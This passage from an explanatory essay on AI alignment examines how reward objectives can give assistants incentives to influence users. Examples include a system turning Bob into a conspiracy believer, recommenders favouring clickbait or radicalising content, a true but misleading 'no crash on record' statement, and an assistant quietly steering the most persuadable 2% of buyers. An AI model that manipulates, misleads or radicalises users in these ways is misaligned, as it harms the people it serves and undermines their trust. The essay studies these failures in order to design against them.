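These systems may have had the wrong objective, but a better one is hard to find. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) looked for one in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, assuming that designers knew exactly what a person would want in every state of mind they could reach. Even with that knowledge, the difficulty remains because different versions of the same person can want different things.

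In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The original Bob rates this at −100. After one showing he becomes a believer, and rates each further showing at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, three showings earn

$$-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$$

and so beat leaving him alone. The researchers compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement they count.

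| Objective | Whose judgement it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each moment's version of the person | It can pay to turn Bob into a believer |
| Final | The person at the end | One successful manipulation is enough |
| Initial | The person at the start | It can lock in whatever they first wanted |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that |
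| Constrained real-time | Each moment's version, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged | One version that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version, none worse off than under inaction | Sometimes only inaction qualifies |

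Several of these correspond to rules for endorsement. The final objective corresponds to approval afterwards and has the same weakness. The initial objective resembles judging every message by the standards Nora held before the conversation.

Even a system that pursues the initial objective can change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original wish keeps pushing him to write, even though he becomes constantly unhappy with the result.

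Shortening a system's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon favours it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence people in ways that take many steps, and to benefit from doing so.

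The researchers' own objective, "unambiguously desirable", is the most cautious. Bob originally wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but once he believes them he wants it always to, so the system may only leave him alone. That is a good result for Bob, but the researchers note that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence seems desirable. If the −100 and +100 came from a pupil who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, the objective would forbid the lessons too. So the numbers alone don't determine whether an influence is teaching or indoctrination. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of this.

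The assistant has to say something to Bob, and what it says will change him, even though the rule restricting its aims seems to avoid the choice between versions of him. The rule seems to avoid that choice because an assistant with no stake in Bob's beliefs doesn't need to know which version to serve.

### Misleading without an aim

Suppose the assistant's only reward comes from the auditor, and it tells Nora that there is no crash on record. This is true, but the previous owner repaired the car privately and never reported the damage. Nora concludes that the car has never crashed. The assistant didn't choose its words for that effect, so the rule permits the statement. A truth rule that also covered misleading omissions might require the assistant to add that private repairs don't appear in the records.

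Such accidents can also do systematic damage. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user who would be radicalised by the content he finds most interesting. A system that aims only to interest him will radicalise him, even though it has no incentive to do so. Restricting the speaker's aims therefore doesn't remove the need to check what happens to listeners.

A model can also get aims from sources other than training. The MONA paper notes that a model given a "character" by its developers might pursue schemes that its training reward doesn't encourage. The absence of a path in the training diagram is therefore good evidence about what the training rewards, but weaker evidence about what the finished system does.

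### Caring whether the listener understands

Steven Byrnes raises a different objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He likes the idea of an AI that provides relevant information and has no stake in what people end up wanting, and he thinks it fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well. But he wants advanced AI to discover important and unintuitive things and explain them to people, and he doubts that an AI could do this without caring whether they understand. It would have to notice where they are confused and plan how to clear that up, which means aiming at what they will believe.

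The objection defeats the strict rule. Suppose the assistant explains why uneven tyre wear suggests a bent suspension, and Nora looks puzzled. The assistant should try another explanation because it predicts that she will follow that one better, but the requirement that $g(k,b) = g(k,b')$ forbids this.

An experiment on a related problem suggests that a complete cut can block good influence along with bad. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) wanted a language model's reports to stay the same under pressure, flattering phrasing or appeals to prestige, but to change when the model received real evidence. Models that learned only to resist pressure also resisted new wordings of it, but their score for responding to evidence fell to 0.01. Yang and Yeung had more success by comparing the model's report with the one it would give without that pressure in its context, which resembles the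 baseline in path-specific objectives. The parallel is limited because their model was receiving influence and Nora's assistant is exerting it, but in both cases the designers have to let one kind of influence through and block another.

For the assistant, they could separate its predictions into $u$, what Nora will understand, and $c$, what she will conclude. The weaker rule is

$$g(k, u, c) = g(k, u, c')$$

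Predictions about her understanding may now affect the choice of message, and predictions about her conclusion may not. This works like endorsing one field of a web page. To train for it, an examiner could test Nora afterwards, asking what a bent suspension does to tyres and what else could cause the same wear:

message → understanding → test score → reward

understanding → conclusion → purchase

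No path from her conclusion reaches the reward, so the assistant should have no incentive to make her buy the car or walk away.

The separation fails where understanding something means accepting it. Someone who fully understands a valid proof believes the theorem, so the assistant can't aim at understanding and be indifferent to belief. This is probably harmless for mathematics and undisputed accident reports. It matters more when the facts bear on what a person values. If the assistant explains how farmers keep pigs and Nora stops eating pork, the rule permits that, however one judges Harms's pig example.

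The diagram may also be missing an arrow from Nora's wish to buy the car to her test score. People study harder when they care about the subject, so if she already wants the car, she may read its papers more carefully and do better on the test. Her wish to buy then lies on a path to the reward, and the assistant gains by encouraging it. Designers could apply the path-specific method here and calculate her score as if her wish to buy had stayed at its baseline, but they would need a detailed model of how her wishes affect her learning.

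The examiner's choice of questions also matters a lot. If the test covered insurance but not repairs, the assistant could earn full marks by explaining the cheap insurance in detail. The examiner might have a stake in whether she bought the car, even though the assistant would not.

A designer can at least check for one-sidedness with matched cases. In half, the evidence shows that the car has crashed, and in the other half, equally strong evidence shows that it hasn't. An assistant that is indifferent to the conclusion should leave buyers equally well informed in both halves. If buyers reliably understand the good news better than the bad, something in the assistant's training has probably favoured sales. The check requires many buyers, a fair test and evidence that is equally hard to explain in both halves. It would also have to cover unusual buyers, since an assistant could treat most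 people evenly but steer the 2% who are easiest to persuade.
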